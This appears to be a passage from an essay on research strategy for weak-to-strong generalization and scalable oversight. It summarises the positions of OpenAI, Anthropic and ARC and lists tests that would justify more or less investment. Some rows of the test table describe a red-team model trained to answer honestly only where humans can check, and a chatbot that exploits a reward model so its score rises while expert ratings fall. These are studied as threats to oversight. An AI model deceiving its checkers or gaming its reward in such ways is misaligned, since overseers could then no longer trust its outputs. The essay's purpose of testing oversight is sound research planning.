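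Part of the disagreement arises because "weak-to-strong generalization" refers both to a collection of training techniques and to the experimental setup for testing them. Burns and colleagues point out that the setup can be used to compare oversight methods as well as their own techniques, so a manager who doubts the techniques can still have good reason to fund the setup.

### Where laboratories and funders have put their effort

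When Burns and colleagues published their results in December 2023, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman AI in general. OpenAI was particularly enthusiastic about weak-to-strong work, but the size of the programme doesn't show how much money went to that topic.

Anthropic has recommended this research but has not clearly committed to doing it. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization under scalable oversight, alongside recursive oversight, in which AI assistants help improve the labels, and methods for identifying honest answers. Anthropic considers systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit the hardest case, and calls for test beds built around them. But it says these are not necessarily directions it is working on, and that it lacks the capacity to invest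 in many of them. Its website describes the alignment team's work more broadly, as training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless and testing whether Claude stays that way.

Anthropic has since used weak-to-strong supervision as a proxy for scalable oversight in its 2026 study of automated researchers. This was a real investment, though partly in a problem that was convenient for testing automated research.

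| Organization | What it says about generalization | Where it has put its own effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | a possible key ingredient of alignment | a dedicated team, and grants for alignment more broadly |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | a direction in which it would like to see more work | training and testing Claude, with weak-to-strong supervision as a problem for automated researchers |
| ARC, 2026 | promising, but the bets are likely to fail together | mechanistic explanations |

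None of these positions supports making weak-to-strong techniques the main safeguard for a superhuman model, but they support a modest programme, since the experiments are cheap and can also test other methods. The programme would do more good by studying errors like those people make than by raising PGR further with small models as supervisors.

### Findings that should change the allocation

A research manager could decide in advance which results would justify more staff and which would justify moving people elsewhere.

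| Test | Result in favour of more elicitation research | Result in favour of less |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts label questions that experts can answer, and strong students train on the labels | students correct mistakes that most non-experts share | students repeat them, and larger students do so more |
| Developers train a chatbot to score well with a weak-to-strong reward model | experts' ratings rise along with the score | the score rises while experts' ratings fall |
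| A red team trains a model to answer honestly only where people can check | the technique still recovers what the model knows elsewhere | the technique returns the false answers |
| Researchers predict, without labels, the tasks on which a technique will fail | the predictions hold on new tasks | failures remain a surprise |
| Judges with AI help take on harder tasks | their accuracy levels off while the strong model keeps improving | their accuracy keeps pace with the model |
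| ARC applies its estimators to trained networks | the estimators do no better than sampling | they predict failures that no test had shown |

The last two rows concern the alternatives, because elicitation becomes more valuable if they stall. Christiano expects that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so a manager may not have to wait long for evidence.

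The test with non-experts should probably come first. It costs much less than training a chatbot or a red team's models, and it addresses the doubt that affects nearly every published result. The chatbot test should probably come next, because a reward model that is accurate on fixed questions may still have weaknesses that a chatbot learns to exploit. If students repeat the mistakes that people share, a higher PGR with a small model as supervisor would not be a good reason to hire more people for this work.
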